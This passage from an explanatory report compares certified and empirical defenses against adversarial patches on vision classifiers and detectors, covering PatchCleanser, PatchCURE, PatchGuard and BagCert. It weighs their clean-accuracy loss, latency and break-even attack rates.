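# What adversarial patch defenses cost in clean accuracy and computing time

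## What a patch defense costs, and how the cost is measured

An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a computer-vision model err. An attacker can print the pattern and wear it or stick it to an object, so that it appears in every camera image of the scene. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but nearly all of them reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which contain no patch, and add computing time to every frame. A vehicle or a surveillance camera processes almost nothing but ordinary images, so these drawbacks matter as much as the protection.

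### How a patch attack works

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a patch that works against image classifiers, models that give a whole picture one label. They pasted a pattern into a training image at a random place, size and angle, adjusted its pixels to raise the probability the classifier gave to a class of their choice, and repeated this over many images. The patch also works on scenes that were not in the training set. In their demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labeled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence after they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table. They argue that a classifier must give one label to a picture with several things in it, so it learns to pick out the most salient one, and the sticker is more salient to the network than any real object.

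Object detectors draw a box around each object and attach a confidence score, so an attacker can try to make a box disappear. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, did this to YOLOv2, which scores how likely each candidate box is to contain an object of any kind. They optimized a patch, meant to be about 40 cm square, to lower that score on photographs of pedestrians from the INRIA dataset. When they pasted it digitally onto the dataset's test images, recall (the share of people the detector finds) fell from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise lowered recall only to 87.14%, so covering part of the body explains little of the drop. A printed copy also worked on video when the holder kept it in the right position, but they gave no recall figure for it.

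Detectors are still vulnerable to adversarial patches after seven years of newer models. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) optimized patches against YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 and lowered their scores on INRIA to 7.42 and 6.95 out of 100. Patches made for one detector also worked on others. In every pairing of the eight detectors they tested, the attacked detector scored 45 or lower.

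To compare defenses, researchers first have to fix what the attacker may do. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who has full knowledge of the model, chooses where to place the patch, and can give its pixels any values. The most common test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses one square patch of 32×32 pixels anywhere on a 224×224 image. The patch covers 2% of the pixels and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. A defense that protects against every such square also protects against a patch of any other shape that fits inside it. This protection doesn't extend to a larger patch or to two patches at once, so those need separate figures.

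### Accuracy, average precision and clean cost

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test images, such as the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is accuracy on images with no patch, and the clean cost of a defense is the number of percentage points by which it lowers clean accuracy. This drop must be measured from the accuracy of the ordinary model that an operator would otherwise run. Some defenses rebuild the network in a form that is easier to protect, and the clean cost includes the accuracy lost in rebuilding, before any defensive step runs.

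Detectors need a different score because they can miss objects and also report objects that are not there. A predicted box counts as right if it overlaps a human-drawn box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Evaluators sort the predicted boxes by confidence and, at each step down the list, compute precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision, or AP, is the area under the curve of precision against recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. AP@0.5 requires an overlap of at least one half. The main score on COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, averages AP over ten overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is lower than AP@0.5 for the same detector. AP summarizes the whole curve, but a working alarm uses a single confidence threshold. Thys and colleagues set theirs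 at 0.4 and counted how many alarms the patch suppressed, which is closer to what a security guard would care about.

### Four families of defense, two kinds of guarantee

Detect-and-blank defenses use a rule or a second model to find the patch, then paint over it before the main model runs. Mask-everywhere defenses cover each possible patch location in turn and compare the model's outputs. Purification defenses replace suspect pixels with newly generated, harmless ones. Certified defenses structure the computation so that it is possible to prove that no patch of a stated size and number can change certain results. Some do this by limiting the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one internal feature of the model, so that a small patch corrupts only a few features. Masking everywhere can also support a proof, so the families overlap.

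An empirical defense has no proof of robustness, so its robustness is known only from the attacks its developers tried. An adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defense, can reduce accuracy much further. Chiang and colleagues tested Local Gradient Smoothing, which dampens regions where pixel values change sharply, on ImageNet images with a 42×42 patch. Accuracy was 78% when the attack ignored the defense and 14% when the attack's optimization included the smoothing step. For Digital Watermarking, which masks regions with suspiciously large gradients, accuracy fell from 56% to 13%. Even these attacks were weak, because they could place the patch only in the corners of the image. Any empirical robustness figure is an upper bound that a better adaptive attack may lower.

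Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct answer provably survives every allowed patch. It is a lower bound, so a figure of 60% means that no attacker who keeps to the stated patch size can push accuracy on that test set below 60%. Calculating it requires the true label of each image, which is not available for live camera footage. The figure therefore estimates how the system will do on similar images but does not guarantee a correct answer on any particular frame.

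A recovery certificate guarantees the right answer even with a patch in view. This is stronger than an alert-only certificate, which guarantees either the right answer or an alarm. The alert-only guarantee is easier to achieve because the system can abstain whenever its masked outputs disagree. False alarms on clean images count as wrong answers, so they lower clean accuracy. An alarm also gives no prediction of what is ahead, so a vehicle needs a fallback for those frames.

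### Latency, throughput and why they part ways

The basic unit of computation is the forward pass, one run of the model on one image. A defense that compares 40 masked copies of an image needs about 40 forward passes, while an undefended model needs one. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed 17 certified defenses in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* and put the usual overhead at 10 to 100 times the computation of an undefended model. They also asked industry which computing limits defenses should be designed to meet.

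For live video at 30 frames a second, a new image arrives every 33.3 milliseconds, and this frame budget is the obvious limit on computing time. The literature reports two timing figures, latency and throughput, but only latency can be compared directly with the frame budget. Latency is the time until one image has its answer, and throughput is the number of images the system processes per second. Each could be calculated from the other if computers handled images strictly one at a time, but graphics processors (GPUs) work most efficiently on batches. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, measured the throughput of ViT-B, a widely used vision transformer, at several batch sizes on one workstation GPU. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

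| Images per batch | Images per second | Time to process the batch | Time for one 30-frame camera to fill it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 9 ms | 0 ms |
| 4 | 191 | 21 ms | 100 ms |
| 8 | 189 | 42 ms | 233 ms |
| 32 | 200 | 160 ms | 1,033 ms |

With batches of 32, the system handles 200 images a second, more than six times what one camera produces. But the first frame of each batch waits over a second for the other 31 to arrive, then another 160 ms for its result. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 16 meters in that time. Several cameras that shoot at the same instant can fill a batch without waiting, but eight of them would still exceed the frame budget here, because a batch of eight takes 42 ms.

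Many papers instead report FLOPs, the number of floating-point operations in a forward pass, because the count doesn't depend on the machine. But it predicts time only loosely. In the measurements of Xiang, Wu and colleagues, the convolutional network ResNet-50 needs 4.1 billion operations per image and ViT-B needs 17.6 billion, yet a single image takes 11.8 ms on ResNet-50 and 7.5 ms on ViT-B. In batches of four, ResNet-50 is faster, processing about 54% more images per second. A GPU can run many independent operations at once, but operations that depend on earlier results have to wait for them, however small they are. *The Framework Tax* (2023) makes the same point about language models. *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models* (2022), a survey, adds that time also depends on memory access and the choice of software library, and notes that researchers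 disagree on whether a multiplication followed by an addition is one operation or two. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) gives examples of model rankings that reverse when the cost measure changes, and concludes that no single measure is enough.

A patch defense can run 40 masked copies of an image through the GPU as one batch, which takes less time than running them one by one but uses more memory. Some defenses do extra work only when their first outputs disagree, which happens more often on attacked images. Xiang, Wu and colleagues, like most others, time their models on clean images, so a defense that meets its time limit per frame in the benchmark might exceed it on a frame that contains a patch.

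### The break-even attack rate

Suppose a share p of all images contains a patch. Without a defense the model has accuracy A on clean images and R on attacked ones. With the defense these become A − c and R + g, where c is the clean cost and g is the gain under attack. Average accuracy over all images is then

without the defense: (1 − p)A + pR

with the defense: (1 − p)(A − c) + p(R + g)

The difference is pg − (1 − p)c. The defense raises average accuracy when this is positive, which happens once p exceeds

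p* = c / (c + g)

The break-even attack rate, p*, is the share of images that must contain a patch for a defense's accuracy gain on attacked images to offset its loss on clean ones. If a hypothetical classifier is 80% accurate on clean images and 10% accurate on attacked ones, and a defense changes these figures to 78% and 60%, then the loss c is 2 points, the gain g is 50 points, and p* = c/(c + g) = 2/52, or about 3.8%. That is one image in 26. A camera that runs all day would have to be under attack for more than two minutes of every hour, which is far more than most cameras will face.

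An estimate of g from an empirical defense may be too high. If an adaptive attack cuts the defended accuracy in this example from 60% to 14%, the gain shrinks to 4 points and the break-even rate rises to 2/6, or one image in three. A certified figure is safer to use, because the real gain is at least as large and the real break-even rate is no higher.

Average accuracy also treats all errors alike, which is hard to justify for a stop sign. If one error under attack does as much harm as w ordinary errors, the gain counts w times and the formula becomes p* = c / (c + wg). With w = 100, the invented defense breaks even at 2/5,002, or about 0.04% of images, which is under two seconds per hour. The case for a defense can therefore depend almost entirely on w, a judgment about consequences that benchmarks don't provide. There are reasons to set w well above one. A detector that misses a pedestrian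 in one clean frame will often find the pedestrian in the next, whereas a patch stays in view and produces the same error frame after frame, at a moment the attacker chose. If the defense takes so much computing time that an operator has to skip frames or run a smaller model, the accuracy lost that way is also part of c.

For detectors the formula is only approximate, because the AP of a combined image set is generally not the average of the APs of its parts. Suppose the detector finds the only person in one set with confidence 0.5 and reports no false boxes. The AP is 100. In a second set, it finds the only person with confidence 0.95 and reports a false box with confidence 0.9. The AP is again 100, because the correct box ranks first. When the two sets are pooled, the false box ranks above the correct box from the first set, and the combined AP is about 83. Mixing clean and attacked images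 has the same effect on a larger scale, so a break-even rate computed from two AP figures is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Why figures from different papers don't line up

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defenses under one protocol because earlier evaluations had used different parameters, attacks and patch placements. Some of those evaluations had scored a defense by how accurately it located the patch, but Zheng and colleagues found that the defense that located patches most accurately did not protect detectors best.

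Scores can start from different baselines. Thys et al. and Yan et al. treat the detector's own output on clean images as the truth, so their undefended detectors start at 100. Scored against human annotations, the same detectors would start lower, and hiding the same number of people would lower the score by fewer points. The base model also affects clean accuracy. On ImageNet, ViT-B reaches 83.7% and ResNet-50 reaches 80.1%, so a defense can look 3.6 points better because it was built on ViT-B. Extra training data has a similar effect, and Xiang, Wu et al. retrained without it when they compared their defenses with earlier work.

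Patch size needs the same care, because the share of the image a patch covers depends on the image size. A 42×42 patch is 2% of a 299×299 image, a common input size for some classifiers, and 3.5% of a 224×224 one. Image size also affects computing time. Xiang, Wu and colleagues used images 224 pixels on a side, Zheng and colleagues used 416, and Yan and colleagues used 640, so the largest images have about eight times as many pixels as the smallest. Computing time also depends on the GPU and the batch size, and the table above shows that batch size alone can change throughput by three quarters on identical hardware.

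Readers can easily overlook whether a reported time includes the detector. If a patch finder takes 15 ms per image and the detector takes 25 ms, a paper may accurately report 15 ms, which is within a 33.3 ms frame budget. But running both in sequence on the same GPU takes 40 ms, so the system drops frames.

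## PatchCleanser: masking every place a patch could be

PatchCleanser is a certified defense that masks every possible patch location in turn. On ImageNet it lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point and takes roughly sixty times the computing time of an undefended classifier. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced it in *PatchCleanser* (2021), published at USENIX Security in 2022. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still calls it the state of the art among certified defenses for single-label images.

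Earlier certified defenses that scaled to ImageNet needed networks with small receptive fields, and the best of them had a clean accuracy of about 55%. PatchCleanser changes only the images that go into the classifier, so an operator can keep a modern network with an accuracy above 80%. A good classifier can usually still recognize a dog when a black square hides part of the picture. If the square covers the whole patch, none of the patch reaches the classifier, and the label is usually right. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so PatchCleanser tries many squares and gets a label for each. At least one of these labels is free of the attacker's influence, but an attacker who knows the defense can make the labels from all the copies where the patch is still visible agree with one another, so PatchCleanser has to work out which label to trust.

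### A set of masks that is sure to cover the patch

A mask no bigger than the patch would have to visit all 37,249 positions of a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image. Larger masks can move in bigger steps. Consider a single row of n pixels, a patch p pixels wide, and masks that start s pixels apart. Some mask is sure to cover the patch if each mask has a width of

m = p + s − 1

To see why, put one mask at pixel 0 and the next at pixel s. The mask at pixel 0 ends at pixel p + s − 2. A patch that sticks out past that edge must start at pixel s or later, which is where the next mask begins. The number of masks needed is

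⌈(n − m) / s⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. The last mask always sits flush against the end of the row, even if that makes the final step shorter.

If a row has 6 pixels and the patch is 2 pixels wide, a step of 1 requires 5 masks, each 2 pixels wide, starting at pixels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A step of 2 requires 3 masks, each 3 pixels wide, starting at pixels 0, 2 and 3. A patch on pixels 1 and 2 lies under the mask that starts at 0, and a patch on pixels 4 and 5 lies under the mask that starts at 3. The larger step takes two fewer runs of the classifier, but each mask hides half the row instead of a third.

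An operator chooses a maximum of k masks per row and sets the step to ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉. For a photograph, the same rule applies separately to height and width. The table gives the masks for a 32×32 patch on a 224×224 image, calculated from these formulas. The last column counts the different pairs of masks needed for the proof below, including each mask paired with itself.

| Masks per side | Masks in total | Step (pixels) | Mask size (pixels) | Image hidden by one mask | Pairs of masks |
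|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 97 | 128×128 | 33% | 10 |
| 3 | 9 | 65 | 96×96 | 18% | 45 |
| 6 | 36 | 33 | 64×64 | 8% | 666 |

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal use 36 masks by default. Even with that many masks, each one has four times the area of the patch it is meant to cover.

### Two rounds and three outcomes

In the first round, PatchCleanser makes 36 copies of the image, puts a different mask on each, and runs the classifier on all of them. If all 36 labels are the same, as they usually are for a clean image, it returns that label and stops.

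If the labels differ, PatchCleanser takes the most frequent one as the majority label and tests each mask that gave a different label. It leaves that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and runs the classifier on the resulting two-mask copies. If every copy gets the label that the first mask gave alone, PatchCleanser returns that label, even if only one mask out of 36 produced it in the first round. If any copy gets a different label, PatchCleanser moves on to the next mask. If no mask passes the test, it returns the majority label.

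The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a dog with a patch on it. The model labels most of the one-mask copies "cat", one "dog" and one "fox". Adding further masks to the "dog" copy always gives "dog", so PatchCleanser returns that label. Adding further masks to the "fox" copy gives mixed labels, so PatchCleanser discards "fox".

When one masked copy gets a different label from the others, the mask may have removed a patch or hidden an important part of a clean object, so a second round of masking is needed to tell which. If the mask removed the patch, the attacker no longer influences that copy, and adding another mask should not change its label. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover it, and the label is likely to change.

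### Why correct labels under every pair of masks guarantee the answer

The guarantee applies to an image if the classifier labels the patch-free image correctly under every pair of masks in the set. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal call this two-mask correctness. A pair can be the same mask twice, so the classifier must also be correct under every single mask.

Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch of the assumed size. Some mask covers the patch completely, so the attacked image and the clean image are identical under that mask. The classifier therefore labels that copy correctly, whatever the patch looks like. One can then check that none of the three outcomes can produce a wrong answer.

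If all first-round labels agree, they agree with the label from the mask that covers the patch, which is right.

PatchCleanser returns a dissenting label only if the classifier gave that label to every two-mask copy in the test. One of the second masks covered the patch, so the copy with that mask was the clean image under two masks, and its label was right. The returned label is the same, so it is right too.

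Now suppose PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label and this label is wrong. The image with the patch masked got the right label in the first round, so it disagreed with the majority. In the second round, every copy made from that image was the clean image under two masks, so all 36 copies got the right label. PatchCleanser would have returned that label instead of falling back on the majority, which is a contradiction.

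The proof holds for any classifier architecture and any patch content, so an adaptive attack cannot defeat it. But it holds only for patches up to the assumed size p, because a larger patch may not fit under any mask.

Two-mask correctness is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so some images without a certificate also survive attacks. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal attacked 1,000 ImageNet images and certified 63.6% of them. With the defense, accuracy was 77.2% under a weak attack and 69.9% under one with more optimization steps and ten patch locations instead of one. The undefended ViT's accuracy fell to 1.7% and 0% under the same attacks. The researchers computed the patches against the undefended model, so an attack aimed at PatchCleanser might bring accuracy closer to the certified 63.6%.

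### The price in accuracy

On ImageNet, with one square patch covering 2% of the image, the original paper reports 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified robust accuracy for a ViT. The same ViT reaches 84.8% without the defense, so PatchCleanser lowers its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. This model benefited from pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger image collection. Xiang, Wu and colleagues later tested PatchCleanser on a ViT-B trained without that extra data and measured 82.5% clean accuracy and 61.1% certified robust accuracy, against 83.7% clean accuracy without the defense. This loss of 1.2 points is the fairer figure to compare with other defenses. On a ResNet-50, they measured 78.3% clean accuracy, 1.8 points below the undefended network, and 53.1% certified robust accuracy. The clean loss is probably larger for the ResNet-50 because hiding part of an image affects convolutional networks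 more than vision transformers.

PatchCleanser loses little clean accuracy because it overrules the majority label only when a dissenting label passes 36 further tests. The loss also depends little on the patch size the operator assumes. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal kept the number of masks at 36 and enlarged them to handle bigger patches. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% even for a 112×112 patch, a quarter of the image. Certified accuracy fell much faster, to 46.1% for a 64×64 patch and 20.5% for a 112×112 one. An operator who is unsure of the patch size can therefore assume a large one, which lowers certified accuracy much more than clean accuracy.

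Other shapes and numbers of patches need other mask sets. To cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the image's pixels, the paper combines masks built for six different rectangles. This certifies 49.8% of 500 ImageNet images, compared with 68.2% when the patch can only be a 1% square. For two patches, each first-round mask becomes a pair of masks, and an image is certified only if the classifier labels it correctly under every combination of four masks. With two 1% squares, 45.8% of the 500 images were certified, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% square.

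If a strong attack drives the undefended ViT-B's accuracy to zero, as it did with the original ViT, PatchCleanser's certified gain on attacked images is at least 61.1 points. It loses 1.2 points on clean images, so it raises average accuracy once 1.2 / (1.2 + 61.1), or 1.9%, of images contain a patch. If an error under attack counts as much as 100 ordinary errors, this break-even rate drops to about 0.02%, which is less than one second of video per hour. Both rates consider only accuracy and assume that the system can process every frame.

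Certified accuracy is about 20 points lower than clean accuracy, and much of this gap comes from images where a pair of masks hides features the classifier needs. The original paper found that large objects are easier to certify than small ones, and that results vary widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs but only 4% of the images of screens.

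Training on masked images can narrow the gap. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal fine-tuned their classifiers on images with two 128×128 squares blanked out at random places, a technique called Cutout. This raised certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% for a ResNet and from 59.4% to 62.1% for a ViT, and clean accuracy also rose slightly. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) replaces the random squares with masks chosen to confuse the classifier. Because trying every pair of masks would take too much computation, the method finds the most confusing single mask for each training image, then the worst second mask to add to it.

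### The price in computing time

The table compares the two latency measurements of PatchCleanser with a ViT, both taken one image at a time on a single GPU. In the original paper, the defended rows come from a sample of 5,000 images, so their accuracies differ slightly from the ones above.

| Source and GPU | Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, RTX 2080 Ti | Undefended | 84.8% | none | 16.7 ms |
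| | 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 78.8 ms |
| | 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672.4 ms |
| Xiang, Wu and colleagues, RTX A4000 | Undefended | 83.7% | none | 7.5 ms |
| | Cheaper setting | 82.0% | 55.1% | 82.7 ms |
| | Most robust setting | 82.5% | 61.1% | 460.6 ms |

In the newer measurement, the most robust setting takes 61 times as long as the undefended model. It needs 1,205 billion operations per image, about 68 times the undefended model's 17.6 billion, and 2.3 GB of GPU memory instead of 0.36 GB. At 30 frames a second, almost 14 frames arrive while the system processes one.

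Larger batches speed up the undefended ViT-B considerably but barely help PatchCleanser, because a single image already produces dozens of masked copies. PatchCleanser processes 2.0 images a second one at a time and 2.1 in batches of 4, 8 or 32.

The faster setting is the better trade-off, since it runs more than five times as fast and loses half a point of clean accuracy and 6 points of certified accuracy. Even so, it takes 82.7 ms per image, two and a half times the frame budget, on a workstation GPU running nothing else. The original paper's 4-mask setting is at the far end of this trade-off, with masks that each hide a third of the image. This lowers certified accuracy by 18 points, yet each image still takes 78.8 ms on the older GPU.

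Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal suggest running the defense on only some of the frames in a video, or spreading the masked copies over several GPUs. If the work divided perfectly, the most robust setting would need 14 A4000 cards to keep up with one camera. Checking only some frames is more realistic, since a stop sign remains a stop sign from one frame to the next. But the undefended model would keep outputting the wrong label between checks. The system would have to prioritize the slow, defended answer over the fast ones, and a car at 50 km/h travels more than 6 meters before a slow answer arrives. Later designs reduce the number of full passes. PATCHCURE masks the network's internal features rather than the image, and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masking.

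### Why most clean images stop early, and attacked ones may not

The figure of 68 passes is an average. PatchCleanser needs only 36 passes when all 36 first-round labels agree, as they do for most clean images. Minority Reports, an alert-only defense that answers only if all the one-mask labels agree and otherwise raises an alarm, labels 74.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly with a ViT. PatchCleanser would therefore stop after one round on those images, and on a few more whose labels agree but are wrong.

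This implies that the remaining images need much more computation. If the same share holds for the newer ViT-B, at most a quarter of images need more than 36 passes, and those images would need about 126 extra passes on average, equivalent to three or four dissenting masks with 36 tests each. Processing time on clean video would then range from roughly 240 ms for a unanimous frame to a second or more for a difficult one. These are estimates from the averages, but an engineer who has to meet a deadline on every frame needs to plan for the slow frames.

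An attack that would have fooled the undefended model almost always sends the image to the second round. With 64×64 masks 33 pixels apart, usually only one mask covers a 32×32 patch completely. In the simplest case, that mask gives the right label and the other 35 give the attacker's label, so PatchCleanser needs 36 + 36 = 72 passes. In the worst case, every mask would give a different label, and PatchCleanser would test 35 dissenting masks and run 36 × 36 = 1,296 passes in all, or 666 if it reused the results for pairs of masks it had already seen. At the speed Xiang, Wu and colleagues measured, this would take between four and nine seconds. An attacker who cannot change the final answer could still try to delay the system by designing a patch that produces as many different labels as possible.

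The original paper offers a variant, challenger masking, that limits this worst case. It takes one mask as the candidate and applies it together with a challenger, a mask that gave a different label. If the result matches the challenger's label, the method discards the candidate and puts the challenger in its place. Otherwise, it discards the challenger. This continues until all the remaining masks agree. Each mask is a challenger at most once, so 36 masks need at most 71 passes, 36 with single masks and 35 with pairs. Certified accuracy is the same, because the method never discards a mask that covers the patch on an image with two-mask correctness. Clean accuracy is slightly lower, because the method can accept a wrong label after one two-mask test instead of 36. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal preferred the more accurate version, but the variant may be better for a system with a hard time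 limit.

### Certifying costs more than answering

When classifying an image, PatchCleanser checks two-mask copies only if the first-round labels disagree. To certify an image, the classifier must be right under all 666 pairs of masks, so each certified image takes 666 passes. The check can end early only if the image fails, at the first wrong label. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images therefore takes up to 33 million passes, or about 46 hours at 200 masked images a second. Classifying the same images would take under 7 hours at 2.1 images a second. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal provide downloadable two-mask predictions for ImageNet in their code repository, so that others can reproduce the certified results without running these passes.

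Developers need to do this only once for each model and test set. A deployed camera runs only the two-round procedure, so this step doesn't slow it down.

More GPUs would not be enough to compute certificates on live frames, even if the true labels were available, because the proof starts from a clean image and a live frame may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) explains that a certificate for a patched frame must also hold for the clean original and for versions with a patch somewhere else, which can differ from the frame in two places. The defender would then need a version of PatchCleanser built for two patches, with up to four masks at once. Because that version would assume every input has two patches, certifying its own patched inputs would require protection against four patches, and so on. *MRCert* concludes that no defense with a fixed number of masks can avoid this regress.

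### Traffic signs, where a mask can hide the answer

The ImageNet results depend on the classifier recognizing an object with part of it hidden, but a traffic sign often has only one part that matters. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on GTSRB, a dataset of German road sign photographs in 43 classes. They used a small convolutional network with 32×32 inputs and a ResNet-50 with 128×128 inputs, and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. As on ImageNet, they used 36 masks and the rule m = p + s − 1, so for the ResNet-50, the 20×20 patch and a step of 19 give 38×38 masks.

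With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% of test images for the small network and 4.8% for the ResNet-50, because masks over the center of a sign hide the digits that distinguish 30, 50 and 80 km/h limits. A mask near the border raised the small network's error rate to about 3%, but each of the four central masks raised it to between 50% and 59%. An image is certified only if the network classifies it correctly under all 666 mask pairs, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test set met that condition.

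Saxena and colleagues left the defense unchanged and retrained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of its masks. Half the time, they drew one mask of the pair from the central 4×4 block of the grid, so that the network would learn to use what remained visible around the symbol. They call this mask-aware training. The accuracies below are percentages of the test images.

| Classifier and training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, defended |
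|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

Saxena and colleagues report that, with PatchCleanser running, mask-aware training lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points for the small network and 2.4 points for the ResNet-50 compared with ordinary training. The loss is 4.7 points for the small network and 5.5 points for the ResNet-50 when measured from the ordinary undefended networks. This is several times the loss on ImageNet. For the ResNet-50, the share of clean signs that the system misreads rises from 0.8% to 6.3%.

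With ordinary training, the defense lowered accuracy even on attacked images, so no attack rate would justify it. With mask-aware training, the ResNet-50 was 9.1 points more accurate under attack than the ordinary undefended network, which gives a break-even attack rate of 38%. That estimate is based on a weak attack that placed the patch at a random location, and the undefended network was still right three times out of four. If a stronger attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero and the defended network's to its certified minimum of 60.0%, the break-even rate would be about 8%.

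Saxena and colleagues used only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once, so the 0.6-point difference is only 12 images, and another training run might reverse it. The rise in certified accuracy, from almost nothing to more than half, is far too large to be chance. All the patches were digital, and the attack targeted the undefended classifier. An adversary who knows about the masks might therefore reduce accuracy under attack further than reported, but the certified figures don't depend on which attack was used.

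## PatchCURE: guarantees at close to normal speed

PatchCleanser is slow because it runs the whole network on dozens of masked copies of each image. PatchCURE, presented by Xiang, Wu and colleagues at USENIX Security 2024, runs the first part of the network once and repeats only the rest. On their workstation GPU, one of its fastest versions classifies an ImageNet image in 10.3 ms, compared with 460.6 ms for PatchCleanser and 7.5 ms for an undefended ViT-B. But it loses 5.4 points of clean accuracy and certifies 44.2% of images, compared with 61.1% for PatchCleanser. The method masks the network's internal features, which helps only if the patch has affected a small part of them.

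### How a small receptive field contains a patch

A classifier turns an image into a grid of features, each a list of numbers computed from one area of the image, and combines them into a label. That area, called the receptive field, is large in most networks. The final features of ResNet-50 have receptive fields of 483×483 pixels, larger than the 224×224 image, so a patch anywhere can influence nearly all of them. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) tested a patch covering 3% of the pixels on 5,000 ImageNet images. The patch raised the share of ResNet-50 features that would by themselves give the wrong label from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. The patch also produced abnormally large feature values, which outweighed the others when the network averaged them.

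Suppose the patch is p pixels wide, each feature has a receptive field r pixels wide, and neighboring receptive fields start s pixels apart. The patch can influence at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features in a row. If the patch starts at pixel a, a receptive field overlaps it only if it starts somewhere from pixel a − r + 1 to pixel a + p − 1. That range contains p + r − 1 pixels, and only every s-th pixel is a starting point.

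BagNet-17 is a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, which reduce each feature's receptive field to 17×17 pixels. Neighboring receptive fields are 8 pixels apart, and a 224×224 image produces 26×26 features. A 32×32 patch can influence at most (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6 features in each direction, or 36 of the 676 features (about 5%).

The restriction lowers clean accuracy because a feature that depends on 17×17 pixels can capture a texture or an edge but not how distant parts of an object fit together. When Xiang, Wu and colleagues trained undefended versions of these networks with a modern recipe, clean accuracy was 67.3% for BagNet-17, 73.0% for BagNet-33 and 74.7% for BagNet-45, compared with 80.1% for ResNet-50. A wider receptive field recovers some accuracy but lets the patch affect more features. In the PatchGuard experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, widening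 the field from 17 to 33 pixels raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 96.3% and lowered certified accuracy from 86.7% to 86.0%. Narrowing it from 17 to 9 pixels lowered both accuracies.

### PatchGuard and BagCert: fast but inaccurate

PatchGuard replaces the averaging step in BagNet-17. For every class, it finds the 6×6 window of features with the most evidence for that class, deletes the window and adds up what remains. This removes strong evidence that a patch creates for a wrong class, while weaker evidence changes the total too little to matter.

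The proof compares the least evidence the right class could have with the most a wrong class could have. After the deletion, a wrong class can have no more evidence than it had outside the patch on the clean image. The right class may lose all its evidence under the patch, and PatchGuard then deletes a further window of its evidence. If the right class still has the most evidence for all 21×21 = 441 positions of the window, no patch of the assumed size can change the answer.

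PatchGuard has 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 2% patch. Most of the loss in clean accuracy comes from rebuilding the network with a smaller receptive field. In the original paper, clean accuracy fell 19.6 points from ResNet-50 (76.1%) to the undefended BagNet (56.5%), and the window deletion lowered it by only another 1.9 points. The deletion also takes little time. Xiang, Wu and colleagues measured 11.5 ms per image for the whole defense, slightly less than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

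*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduced BagCert, which also uses small receptive fields but replaces the evidence scores with votes. Each of 56×56 = 3,136 regions votes yes or no on every class, so a patch gains nothing by creating huge values. With a 17-pixel receptive field and regions 4 pixels apart, a 32×32 patch reaches at most 12×12 = 144 regions. It can take 144 votes from the right class and give 144 to a rival, so a lead of more than 288 votes is safe. The paper also counts the actual votes at each patch position instead of assuming the worst everywhere, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% without changing the network.

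BagCert certifies the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about 7 minutes, because one forward pass per image provides all the votes needed for the proof. PatchCleanser's certification takes up to 46 hours by the estimate in the previous section, although on a different GPU. But BagCert classifies only 45.3% of clean images correctly, so an operator could hardly use it as the main classifier. Metzen and Yatsura, who developed BagCert, describe such a defense as a fail-safe fallback in automated driving.

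### Voting on strips of the image

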